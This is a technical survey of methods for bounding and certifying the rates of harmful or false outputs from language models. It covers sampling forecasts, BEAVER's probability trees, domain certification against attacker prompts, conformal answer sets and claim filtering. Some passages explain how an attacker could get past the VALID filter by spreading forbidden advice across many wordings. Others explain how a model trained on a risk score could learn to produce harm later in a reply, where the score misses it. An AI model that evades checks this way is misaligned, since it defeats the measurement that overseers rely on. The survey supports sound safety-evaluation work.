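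The rule of three needs independent samples from the population of later uses and a way to recognize failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states two further assumptions that the forecast needs. The line must stay nearly straight up to the deployment size, which is not true of normal, lognormal or bounded distributions, among others. The test must also include the kinds of prompts that will cause the worst failures. If either assumption fails, the forecast can be far too low, and there is no 5% limit on how often this happens. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checks of how well the line fits.

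Suppose one kind of attack makes up 0.32% of prompts, as in one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments. A test of 44 prompts will contain no such attack 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts will contain at least one 94% of the time. If the test contains no such attack, a line fitted to its results gives no information about that attack.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246, and this factor showed no clear trend with model size. The test was harsh because each forecast used only 44 prompts and the factors come from the worst deployment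 size. On some other measures, such as the length of a reply, the forecasts were usually too high.

Angell and colleagues address a different weakness, the computation needed to estimate each prompt's probability by sampling. They use importance sampling, which here means altering the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common and then sampling from the altered model. Each harmful output gets a weight of p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting harmless outputs as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original rate as long as the altered model can produce every output that the original can. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But if the altered model rarely produces some of the original's harmful outputs, most estimates will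 be too low.

They used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts and reported close agreement. For this test, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, using 30% for evaluation and treating the other 70% as the deployment. The test was much easier than a real deployment because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and most requests would have had rewordings in both.

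Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecasting method, so that a line fitted to a small set of prompts predicts the highest scores in a larger set. On the toxic prompts, a version of this fine-tuning designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 for Qwen3-0.6B. They warn that training on a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because a model may learn to fail in ways that the score misses. Their score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could lower it by producing the same harmful content later.

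## Can the probability of a forbidden output be bounded without statistical error?

For one prompt and a short output, someone who can read the model's next-token probabilities can bound the probability of a forbidden output without statistical error. Adding up the probabilities of whole outputs gives limits that hold with certainty, whereas a bound from sampling holds only with a stated confidence, such as 95%. For long outputs, adding up probabilities can still prove a lower limit, but it rarely gives a useful upper limit.

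A different method, domain certification, gives an upper limit that holds for every possible prompt, but only for one exact text at a time.

### The tree of possible outputs

The outputs a model can give to one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds a token, and a path ends when the model draws the end-of-text token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. One run of the model's network, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities of every branch leaving one point.

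*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a toy model that has to write a command for listing the files in a folder. A rule forbids any output that contains `rm`, which deletes files, `chmod`, which changes permissions, or the name of the password file. The model starts with `ls` 60% of the time, `echo` 15%, `rm` 12%, `chmod` 5% and `cat` 5%. The other 3% of the time, it ends without writing anything.

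After one forward pass, 17% of the probability is on outputs whose first token already breaks the rule, whatever text follows. Another 3% is on the empty output, which complies. The other 80% is undecided because it depends on the text that follows. The table shows what happens if we keep expanding the most probable undecided beginning.

| Beginning expanded | Complies | Breaks the rule | Undecided |
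|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 3% | 17% | 80% |
| `ls` | 21% | 17% | 62% |
| `ls -la` | 51% | 17% | 32% |
| `echo` | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| `echo ~` | 66% | 17% | 17% |

Five forward passes are enough to establish that the chance of an output complying is between 66% and 83%. The lower limit is the total probability of finished outputs that comply. The upper limit adds the probability of every undecided branch. This range has no statistical error because the calculation involves no random draws.

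### How BEAVER explores the tree

The program BEAVER carries out this calculation on real models. It stores the beginnings it has explored and their probabilities in a tree called a token trie. The tips of this tree, finished or not, form the frontier. At each step, BEAVER expands the unfinished beginning with the highest probability and updates both limits.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, required a rule whose violation no later text can undo. A ban on `rm` qualifies, but a rule that the output must be a full date does not, because "2024" is not a full date but can become one. Testing whether the text so far could still become a valid date solves this. A later version of the paper drops the requirement by testing finished outputs, and tests unfinished ones only where the rule allows it. In the toy example, testing only finished outputs would take three more forward passes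 to follow the `rm` branch to its end. It would also leave `chmod` undecided, so the range would be 66% to 88%.

The later version also proves that expanding the most probable beginning first keeps the largest undecided branch as small as possible for a given number of forward passes. A beginning is never more probable than the shorter beginning it extends, so after k forward passes BEAVER has expanded exactly the k most probable ones. Any method with k forward passes must miss at least one of the k + 1 most probable, so its largest undecided branch is at least as large as BEAVER's. The rule does not guarantee the smallest total gap, since many small branches can add up to more than one large one. In tests on code, two other selection rules decided slightly more prompts but used 30–40% more forward passes.

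Suresh and colleagues compared BEAVER with a simpler method that draws random outputs and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Its limits are also certain, but it wastes effort on repeats. In one toy example, ten samples took 34 forward passes and produced only four different outputs. With 100 forward passes per prompt on real models, the results were:

- **Formulas for word problems.** The average gap between the limits was 1.3 to 4.4 percentage points for BEAVER, depending on the model, and 9.2 to 34.8 for sampling. BEAVER showed that Qwen2.5-14B's average chance of a right formula was between 39.5% and 43.9%, while sampling gave 35.6% to 70.4%.
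- **Leaked email addresses.** BEAVER proved that Qwen3-4B had more than a 10% chance of revealing a known address on 67 of 100 prompts. Sampling proved this for 15.
- **Insecure code.** With prompts that encouraged insecure code, BEAVER proved a chance above 10% on 68 of 204 prompts for the same model, and sampling on 9.

These outputs had at most 16 or 32 tokens. The certainty also applies only to one prompt at one temperature, and only to the rule as the checking program applies it. That program may be a classifier that makes mistakes. The bounds are only as exact as the probabilities the server reports. Suresh and colleagues attribute small differences between two of their experiments partly to run-to-run variation in these probabilities. Some commercial services do not report the probabilities at all.

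Extending the result to a population of prompts reintroduces statistical error. In the later version's tests, BEAVER proved that Qwen3-4B had more than a 10% chance of writing insecure code on 103 of 300 random prompts for C and C++ code. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the population is 29% to 40%. That share includes only prompts where BEAVER could prove the risk, and 143 of the 300 remained undecided. The other 54 counted as safe, which means only that at least 90% of outputs comply.

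### Lower bounds on rare harmful outputs

A 10% threshold is far too high for outputs that should almost never appear. Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for rare harmful outputs. Whenever the checker labels a beginning as harmful, the program adds that beginning's probability to a running total and stops searching that branch. It therefore never counts the same output twice, and the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

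To find harmful branches sooner, the search favours beginnings that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful text. Nobody can guarantee that this guidance works well. If it works poorly, the search finds fewer harmful outputs and the total is lower, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

Nazeri and colleagues tested the method with requests for dangerous information and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B at temperature 1, they proved that one request had at least a 4 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful output. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful outputs and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2%. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower bound was 2 to 3 in 100 trillion, and the sampling intervals started at 0 and had upper limits of 26% to 28%. At temperature 0.2, the search found no harmful outputs from Phi-4.

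The Phi-4 result adds little, since the softmax formula already gives every output a nonzero probability. Even for Llama, the true rate could be anywhere within a range of five orders of magnitude. The search may be more useful for finding harmful outputs that developers can train the model to avoid.

The proof requires that once a text counts as harmful, it still counts as harmful whatever follows. In most of the experiments, the checker looked for any of three listed terms, so this condition held exactly. But such a checker also counts a refusal as harmful if it mentions one of the terms. A more precise checker may reclassify harmful text as harmless as it continues, for example if an answer quotes dangerous advice and then explains why the advice is wrong. The total could then exceed the true probability.

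Suresh and colleagues wrote their own version of this guided search and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On the task designed to elicit toxic text from Gemma-3-12B, they proved that the chance of a violation was above 10% for 47 prompts with BEAVER and for 20 with the guided search. This comparison covers common violations, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for rare ones.

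### Why long outputs leave a wide gap

An upper bound on the probability of a harmful output has to account for nearly all of the model's output probability, whereas a few harmful outputs can be enough for a lower bound. An output usually counts as compliant only once it has ended, though a violation may appear within a few tokens.

Suppose a model has two equally likely ways to continue once every ten tokens, and no other choices. A 32-token output then has only eight versions, while a 500-token output has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A million forward passes could finish at most a million of these, which together have about a billionth of the total probability. Even if all of them complied, the upper limit on the chance of a violation would still be almost 100%.

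The gap can be wide even for short outputs. BEAVER stops when no undecided branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance. For Qwen3-4B on the 300 code prompts, with at most 32 tokens per output, the results were:

| Tolerance | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap | Prompts left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 220 | 39 points | 176 |
| 0.1% | about 1,160 | 25 points | 143 |
| 0.01% | about 6,130 | 15 points | 99 |

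With 6,130 forward passes, a tester could instead draw about 190 full-length samples, which would give a 95% interval at most about 15 percentage points wide. Ten times as many samples would narrow it to less than 5 points. In the table, about five times as many forward passes reduce the gap by only about 40%. Sampling therefore becomes the better way to narrow the range if a 5% chance of error is acceptable.

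Refusals are hard to certify because they can take so many forms. Suresh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and calculated probability bounds only for the answer that followed. In 301 cases, the reasoning from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse a request for toxic text. BEAVER could prove in only one of these cases that the answer had at least a 90% chance of complying with the rule, because most of the probability was spread over many differently worded refusals, each with a probability below the tolerance.

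### An upper limit for every prompt

The limits from the tree methods don't apply when a user writes a different prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, look for limits that hold for every prompt, including those written by an attacker. They have in mind a company or public body that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject, such as health.

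Let y be a specific text. A system has an atomic certificate of ε for y if its chance of returning y is at most ε for every prompt. It has a domain certificate of ε if this holds for every text in a forbidden set. Since nobody can list every off-topic text, Emde and colleagues use a finite test set in place of the full forbidden set.

Their algorithm, VALID, needs a second model, the guide, which they train only on texts about the permitted subject. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

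1. Draw an answer y from the main model. Let N be its number of tokens and L(y|x) the probability that the main model gave it.
2. Calculate G(y), the probability that the guide would write y without seeing the prompt.
3. Return y if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), where k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise, draw another answer. After T failed attempts, decline to answer.

For every prompt, the chance that the system returns y is then at most

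T·2^(kN)·G(y).

If y fails the test for a given prompt, the system never returns it. If y passes, each attempt draws it with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN)·G(y), so the probability of returning y within T attempts is at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). The prompt does not appear in this bound, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the prompt.

For example, suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an answer has 20 tokens. If the answer is off-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1%, the limit is 0.32²⁰, or about one in 8 billion. If the answer is on-topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 10%, the limit is 3.2²⁰, which imposes no restriction because it is above 1.

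An off-topic answer can pass the test only if the main model was unlikely to give it. In an example from Emde and colleagues, an attacker's prompt that tells the model to repeat "The cow drinks milk" makes that sentence very likely, so the system rejects it. A vaguer question about animals makes the sentence less likely, so it may pass.

### Test results and the cost in refusals

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, the main model was Llama-3-8B and the guide was a much smaller model with 184 million parameters. The off-topic texts were answers to general-knowledge questions.

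With k set so that the system rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic texts in each test had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median off-topic medical test answer, the limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than Llama's probability of giving that answer to its original question.

A domain certificate depends on the worst text in the set, so it is much weaker. With one attempt per prompt, a certificate of 10⁻⁵ for the medical test set required rejecting 15% of on-topic answers. Emde and colleagues also tested PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, counting a question as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the filter accepted the correct written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing more attempts reduces refusals but raises the limit in proportion to the number of attempts allowed, T.

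The guide does not receive the prompt, so it can't check whether an answer fits the question. In one of the paper's examples, "Once a year" is a reasonable reply from a tax chatbot to a question about tax reports, but the same reply could pass when a user asks how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a correct statement from its opposite. VALID can therefore limit the subject of an answer but can't ensure that the answer is correct.

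### One meaning in many texts

An operator usually wants to prevent a kind of answer, such as advice on tax fraud, rather than one exact wording. The chance that the model gives a forbidden answer is the sum of the chances of all the forbidden texts. Emde and colleagues note that they can't calculate a bound on this sum because the set of forbidden texts is too large and hard to define.

A system can be certain to produce forbidden output even when the certified limit on each forbidden text is tiny. With the earlier settings (k = 5, one attempt and 20 tokens), suppose an attacker's prompt makes the main model give off-topic advice every time. At each token, the main model has four equally likely choices, and the guide gives each of them a probability of 1%. There are then 4²⁰, or about a trillion, versions of the advice. The main model gives each token 25 times the probability that the guide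 does, and the test allows up to 32 times, so every version passes. The system therefore gives forbidden advice every time, although the certified limit for each version is about one in 8 billion.

The same problem affects a calculation in the paper. Emde and colleagues suggest that a system handling ten requests a second needs a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ to return a response from the forbidden test set at most once a year. This is correct for a single text, which the system would return at most about 0.3 times a year. For a set of 1,000 texts, the same certificate on each would allow about 300 forbidden responses a year.

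The limits for all off-topic texts of N tokens add up to T·2^(kN) times the guide's total probability of writing such a text. With k = 5, N = 20 and one attempt, the multiplier is about 10³⁰. To prove that the system gives an off-topic answer of this length less than 1% of the time, someone would have to show that the guide does so with probability below about 10⁻³², which sampling from the guide could never establish.

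VALID can still be a good filter without such a proof. At the best threshold in the medical test, it rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of on-topic ones. But these rates come from ordinary questions and answers, so they don't show how often the filter would stop an attacker.

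## Can a set of sampled answers be guaranteed to contain a good one?

A set of sampled answers can be guaranteed to contain a good one, but only on average over prompts, and only as often as the model produces a good answer among its samples. The usual method is conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers. It makes no assumptions about how the model works, but it needs a calibration set of prompts with known good answers, and these must resemble later prompts.

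### How ranks give a guarantee

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a model assigns a probability to each option of a multiple-choice question, and we want a set that contains the right option 90% of the time:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
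2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, score every option in the same way, and return all the options whose scores are at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, for example, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 20%.

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

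With n calibration examples and a target error of ε, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. If that rank is greater than n, as it is with eight examples and a target error of 10%, the method has to return every option. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets get larger.

The 90% coverage is the probability that the answer set contains a right answer when both the calibration set and the new question are drawn at random. Coverage for a fixed calibration set can be higher or lower. Across calibration sets of 99 independent questions, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

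Coverage is also an average over prompts, so a method can reach 90% coverage while always failing on a tenth of the prompts, like the split model in the first section.

### Why the recipe does not work for text

The third step scores every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can score them all. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) adds that the resulting set would be useless even if someone could compute it. An interval such as "between 10 and 12 degrees" describes infinitely many numbers compactly, but a huge set of texts has no comparable description.

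Methods for language models therefore sample a limited number of answers and choose among those. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) began this line of work. For each prompt, its algorithm builds a set as follows:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its quality score is below one threshold. In the experiments, this score is the model's probability for the answer, adjusted for length.
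3. Reject it if its word overlap with an answer already in the set is above a second threshold.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached a third threshold or if the model has produced 20 samples. If not, sample again.

The confidence score can be the number of samples drawn, the highest quality score in the set, or the sum of the quality scores. If every prompt had a known success probability of 30%, the number of samples would be enough, because seven samples contain a good answer 92% of the time. In practice the success probability is unknown and varies between prompts, so the thresholds have to come from calibration data.

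### Choosing three thresholds at once

The rank argument sets one threshold, but this algorithm has three, so Quach and colleagues treat each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test. They run the algorithm on the calibration prompts and count the failures, which are prompts whose final set contains no acceptable answer. A combination passes if a true failure rate of ε would give that many failures or fewer with probability at most δ. The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the same binomial calculation. With 1,000 prompts, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a combination passes if it fails on at most 84 prompts.

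If we tested a thousand combinations this way, some bad ones would probably pass by luck. To limit this risk, we can use one part of the calibration data to order the promising combinations, then test them in that order on another part and stop at the first failure. This procedure can approve a bad combination only if it approves the first bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ. Quach and colleagues then choose the approved combination that best balances small sets with few unnecessary samples.

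The error level ε limits the share of new prompts whose set contains no acceptable answer. The second level, δ, caps the chance that an unrepresentative calibration set leads to thresholds that exceed that limit. With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, at least 95% of possible calibration sets give thresholds that produce sets containing an acceptable answer for at least 90% of new prompts. Split conformal prediction has only one error level because it averages over calibration sets. Both methods' guarantees apply to the population of prompts, not to any particular prompt.

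### Results on X-ray reports, summaries and questions

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with its own automatic standard for an acceptable answer:

- **Radiology reports.** A small model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report was acceptable if a classifier gave it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report.
- **News summaries.** A fine-tuned T5-XL model wrote summaries, which had to share enough wording with a summary written by a person.
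- **Trivia questions.** LLaMA-13B gave short answers, which had to match a reference answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation.

Over 100 random splits of the data for each task, the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, using confidence scores based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by counting samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, counting produced sets of similar size but usually took more unnecessary samples than stopping based on the highest quality score.

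The guarantee depends on the standard for an acceptable answer. In one published example, the algorithm stopped after its third report, which met the automatic standard. That report mentions scarring only at the top of the right lung, while the radiologist described it at the top of both lungs and the base of the left. The report passed because the standard's 14 labels do not distinguish left from right. The target was also very loose, since with ε at 70%, only 30% of the sets had to contain an acceptable report.

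Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds for the user's own standard if every answer accepted during calibration would also satisfy the user. This result doesn't cover a calibration standard that is too lenient, so one that is too strict is safer. The proof also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one population, which excludes conversations where each prompt depends on the last.

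### When none of the samples is good

The limit of 20 samples restricts which coverage targets are possible. If each sample for a prompt has a 1% chance of success, all 20 fail 82% of the time. If too many prompts are like this, no combination of thresholds passes the test and the method returns no sets. For methods based on repeated sampling in general, the coverage target has to stay below the share of calibration questions for which the right answer appeared among the samples (*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, 2026).

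Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, separate the two ways a set can fail. Either none of the samples is good, or at least one is good but the filter removes every good one. The total failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of these two events. They measured the first for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, counting an answer as good if its similarity to the reference reached a chosen level:

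| Similarity required | No good answer in 5 samples | No good answer in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |

Taking four times as many samples cut the failure rate roughly in half, but raising the required similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 made failures with 20 samples about 17 times as common. Even 0.7 may be too lenient, because when Hoche and colleagues tested a different encoder, answers with the key fact changed scored well above 0.7.

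Using a larger model does not guarantee a good answer among the samples either. Azizi drew 50 answers to each of 2,104 questions. The reference answer appeared among them for 61.1% of questions with Qwen3-8B and for 66.0% with Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large.

### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

The missing mass of a set of sampled answers is the total probability of all the outputs that have not appeared in it. It can't be observed directly, but I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of answers that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If 6 answers appeared once each among 20 samples, the estimated missing mass is 6/20, or 0.3.

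This works because the samples whose answers appear only once among the 20 are exactly those that would have been new to someone who had seen the other 19. An answer with probability p appears exactly once in t samples with probability t·p(1 − p)^(t−1). Summing over all answers and dividing by t gives the expected share of such samples. This is the sum of p(1 − p)^(t−1), which is exactly the expected missing mass after t − 1 samples.

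The estimate depends on which answers count as the same. Twenty differently worded letters would each appear once, giving an estimate of 1, so the method needs a way to group answers by meaning.

The estimated missing mass also measures only how much of the model's output is still unseen, whether right or wrong. In an example from Azizi, Qwen3-8B was asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses. Its 50 answers formed two groups, one of 36 represented by Antwerp and one of 14 represented by Madrid. Neither group has only one member, so the estimated missing mass is zero, but the reference answer is Amsterdam.

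### A label for "everything else"

Noorani and colleagues use missing mass to extend conformal prediction to questions where the right answer may not be among the samples. Their method can add an "everything else" label to the set, and this label stands for every answer the model has not produced. If the right answer is not among the samples, a set with this label covers it by definition.

The method first decides how long to sample. After t samples, one more is expected to lower the missing mass by the sum of p²(1 − p)^t over all answers, where p is each answer's probability. Noorani and colleagues estimate this drop as 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of different answers seen exactly twice. With three such answers among 20 samples, one more sample would lower the missing mass by an estimated 6/400, or 1.5 percentage points. Sampling stops once the estimated drop falls below a cut-off, which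 they set to keep the average number of samples within a budget. The estimate is always zero after one sample, so a practical version needs a few samples before it applies the rule. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are noisy when samples are very few.

The second step decides what goes into the set. Each sampled answer gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label "everything else" gets a score of 2 minus the estimated missing mass. Sampled answers therefore score at most 1, and the label scores at least 1. The threshold comes from the same rank argument as before, using the right answer's score for each calibration question, or the label's score if the right answer was not sampled. If the threshold is 1.7, the set includes the label whenever the estimated missing mass is at least 0.3.

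This gives valid coverage for any target, but a set that includes the label is uninformative because the answer could be anything. Noorani and colleagues tested the method on questions about shapes and dates with Llama-3-8B, and on grade-school mathematics with Mixtral-8x7B. The table shows how often the sets included the label. A dash marks a combination they did not report in this comparison.

| Task | 50% target | 80% target | 90% target | 97% target |
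|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0% | 52% | 76% | – |
| Dates | 0% | 47% | 72% | – |
| Mathematics | – | 0% | 0% | 48% |

They also added the label to Quach and colleagues' method. At the 90% target in mathematics, that method included the label in 54% of sets, while the new method included it in none. For dates, the older method included the label in 63% of sets, compared with 72% for the new method, but the older method's coverage was only 84%.

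Azizi's later test was less favourable. It used the scoring rule with a fixed 50 answers per question instead of adaptive sampling, on 29 combinations of model and dataset. At a 90% target, the rule added "everything else" to 85% of sets on average, and to every set in 24 of the 29 combinations. Questions like the museum one may explain this. When the right answer is missing and the estimated missing mass is zero, the calibration score is 2, the highest possible. If more than a tenth of calibration questions are like this, the threshold is also 2 and every set gets the "everything else" label.

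In the same test, the Good-Turing estimate was only slightly better than chance at identifying questions whose right answer was missing. Given one such question and one whose right answer had appeared, it ranked them correctly 55% of the time. A classifier that Azizi trained on other combinations, using features such as group sizes and how often the model refused to answer, did so 78% of the time. The classifier added the label to 46% of sets and still exceeded the 90% target. Without the label, 65% of the sets contained the right answer, so even a perfect detector would have needed to add the label to about 25% of them to reach the target.

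Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied the Good-Turing estimate to training data instead of samples. They proved a lower bound on how often a model with calibrated probabilities must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it cannot work out from other facts. The bound depends on the share of facts that appear only once in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they wrote with two colleagues, builds on the same idea.

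### Working out which targets are possible

Another response to missing answers is to calculate the lowest failure rate that the samples allow. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, draw 20 answers per question and keep those with a high enough confidence score. They include as few answers as possible while satisfying

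(calibration failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target failure rate.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is a failure. Keeping all 20 samples gives the fewest failures and therefore the lowest possible target. For example, if 150 of 2,000 calibration questions have no good sample, the lowest target that can satisfy the rule is 151/2,001, or about 7.5%. The paper's formula for this minimum leaves out the added 1, which makes little difference here. But with 19 calibration questions and no failures, the formula gives a minimum of zero, while the rule requires at least 5%.

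A small calibration set can also make an impossible target look possible. Suppose the model produces no good sample on 15% of questions, and the target is a failure rate of at most 10%. With 19 calibration questions, the rule accepts the target if at most one of them fails, which happens about 20% of the time. The sets would then fail on at least 15% of questions, however many samples they kept.

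Li and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, usually with 2,000 questions for calibration. Average coverage generally fell short when the target error rate was below the floor. Otherwise, it stayed close to or above the target coverage. Adding more samples lowered the floor, but by less each time.

The floor is one number for a whole population of questions, so it can't show which sampled sets lack the right answer. The "everything else" label can flag individual questions, but it is useful only if the method detects missing answers well enough to leave the label off most sets that contain the right answer.

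### What a user gains from the set

A set is most useful to someone who can recognize a good answer. A radiologist can compare three draft reports with the X-ray, and a programmer can run tests on five candidate fixes. For these users, a coverage guarantee limits how often they will search the set and find nothing suitable. A set can also help when all its answers lead to the same decision. If every candidate arrival time is before noon, a traveller can book an afternoon meeting without knowing which one is right, though all of them may be wrong.

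Someone who can't tell which answers are good gains much less. If sets of five contain exactly one good answer 90% of the time and none otherwise, a random choice from the set is good only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest taking the answer with the highest confidence score, but the coverage guarantee does not apply to that choice.

They also propose measuring uncertainty by the average size of the sets. Azizi's results show that small sets can be misleading when right answers are often missing. The target was for 90% of sets to contain the reference answer. Qwen3-8B's sets for one collection of ambiguous instructions averaged 1.0 answers, and 94% of them contained the reference answer. Its sets for SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions, averaged 1.8 answers, but only 37% contained the reference answer.

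The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the other answers can be. A set of five condolence letters meets the standard if one is suitable, even if the other four are offensive. A person can discard those four, but a system that has to send one letter without review needs a guarantee about the letter it sends.

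## Can false claims be filtered out with a guarantee?

A filter can delete claims from an answer so that, with a chosen probability, every remaining claim is true. The guarantee covers the single answer a user receives, not a set of candidates. The probability is still an average over prompts, and "true" means accepted as true by the people or programs that labelled the calibration data. Because the filter can only delete claims, a high target probability may leave little of the answer.

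### Setting the threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced this method, which they call conformal factuality. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. The filter keeps only the claims that score above a threshold.
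4. A language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

We choose the threshold using calibration answers whose claims are already labeled true or false. For each answer, we find the safe threshold, which is the lowest one that removes every false claim. It equals the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the claims at 0.6 and 0.2 are false. Its safe threshold is 0.6, which also removes the true claim at 0.5. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so we set its safe threshold below every possible score.

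With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error level, we sort the 99 safe thresholds and use the 90th smallest. If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, the rank argument from the previous section gives at least a 90% chance that the new answer's safe threshold is no higher than the one we use. In that case, the filter removes all the new answer's false claims. If 90 or more of the calibration answers have no false claims, the filter removes nothing.

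As with answer sets, poor scores don't break the guarantee. They raise the threshold, so fewer claims survive at the same target.

Conformal prediction normally returns a set. Mohri and Hashimoto apply it to a single answer by treating it as the set of all statements that imply it. The answer is true exactly when this set contains the truth. Deleting a claim makes the answer less specific, so more statements imply it and the set grows.

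### Results with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, using 50 prompts from each of three collections: biographies, questions typed into a search engine, and competition mathematics. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. To score a claim, they sampled five more answers and counted how many supported it.

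About a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were entirely true. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For the search questions and the mathematics, about 75% of answers were entirely true before filtering. Filtering raised both figures by about 15 percentage points, and removed about a quarter of the claims for the search questions and a tenth for the mathematics. A newer model that makes fewer false claims would lose less text at the same target if its scores were as good.

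One mathematics problem was to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵. GPT-4 miscalculated i⁻²⁵ as i and got a total of 3i. The filter removed that step, so the answer ended at i + i⁻²⁵ + i. This expression is correct, but the reader still has to simplify it.

The guarantee covers the list of remaining claims. It extends to the rewritten text only if the model that joins the claims neither adds nor drops any. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list next to the text so that users can compare them.

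### Empty answers, uneven topics and disputed labels

An answer with no claims has no false ones, so it counts as a success under the guarantee. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filter reduced a biography of a high jumper to an admission of uncertainty and advice to use a search engine. They respond that such cases were not typical. With a target of 80%, most biographies lost about half of their claims and were still informative. They observed this on the prompts they tested, but the theorem does not limit how many answers come out empty.

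Reliability can also differ between topics. Suppose 80% of prompts are about famous people and the rest are about obscure people. If 95% of the filtered answers about famous people are true, the overall rate is still 90% even when only 70% of those about obscure people are true. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this limitation and the effect of a small calibration set. When they repeatedly split their 50 prompts in half, the share of entirely true answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each test half had only 25 prompts.

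A third objection is that the guarantee is about the labeller's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, accepted subjective claims and rejected unverifiable ones. They point out that the theorem holds for any labeller, whether an expert, a crowd worker or an automatic fact-checker, so the method is flexible.

Careful labellers often disagree about whether a claim is true. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims from biographies and agreed on 73%. The language model gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77%, which supports using it as a judge in place of a person. But if disagreements were independent from claim to claim, two labellers who agree on 73% of claims would agree on all ten claims in an answer only about 4% of the time. Whether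 an answer is "entirely true" may therefore depend on who labels it.

There is also no agreed way to split an answer into claims. If one claim combines a true birthplace with a false birth date, the filter must keep or delete both. If they are separate claims, it can keep the birthplace and delete the date. How the answer is split matters even more for Mohri and Hashimoto's weaker guarantee, that at least a given share of the remaining claims are true. An answer with four true claims and one false one is 80% true. If we split the false claim into three false ones, the same text is 57% true.

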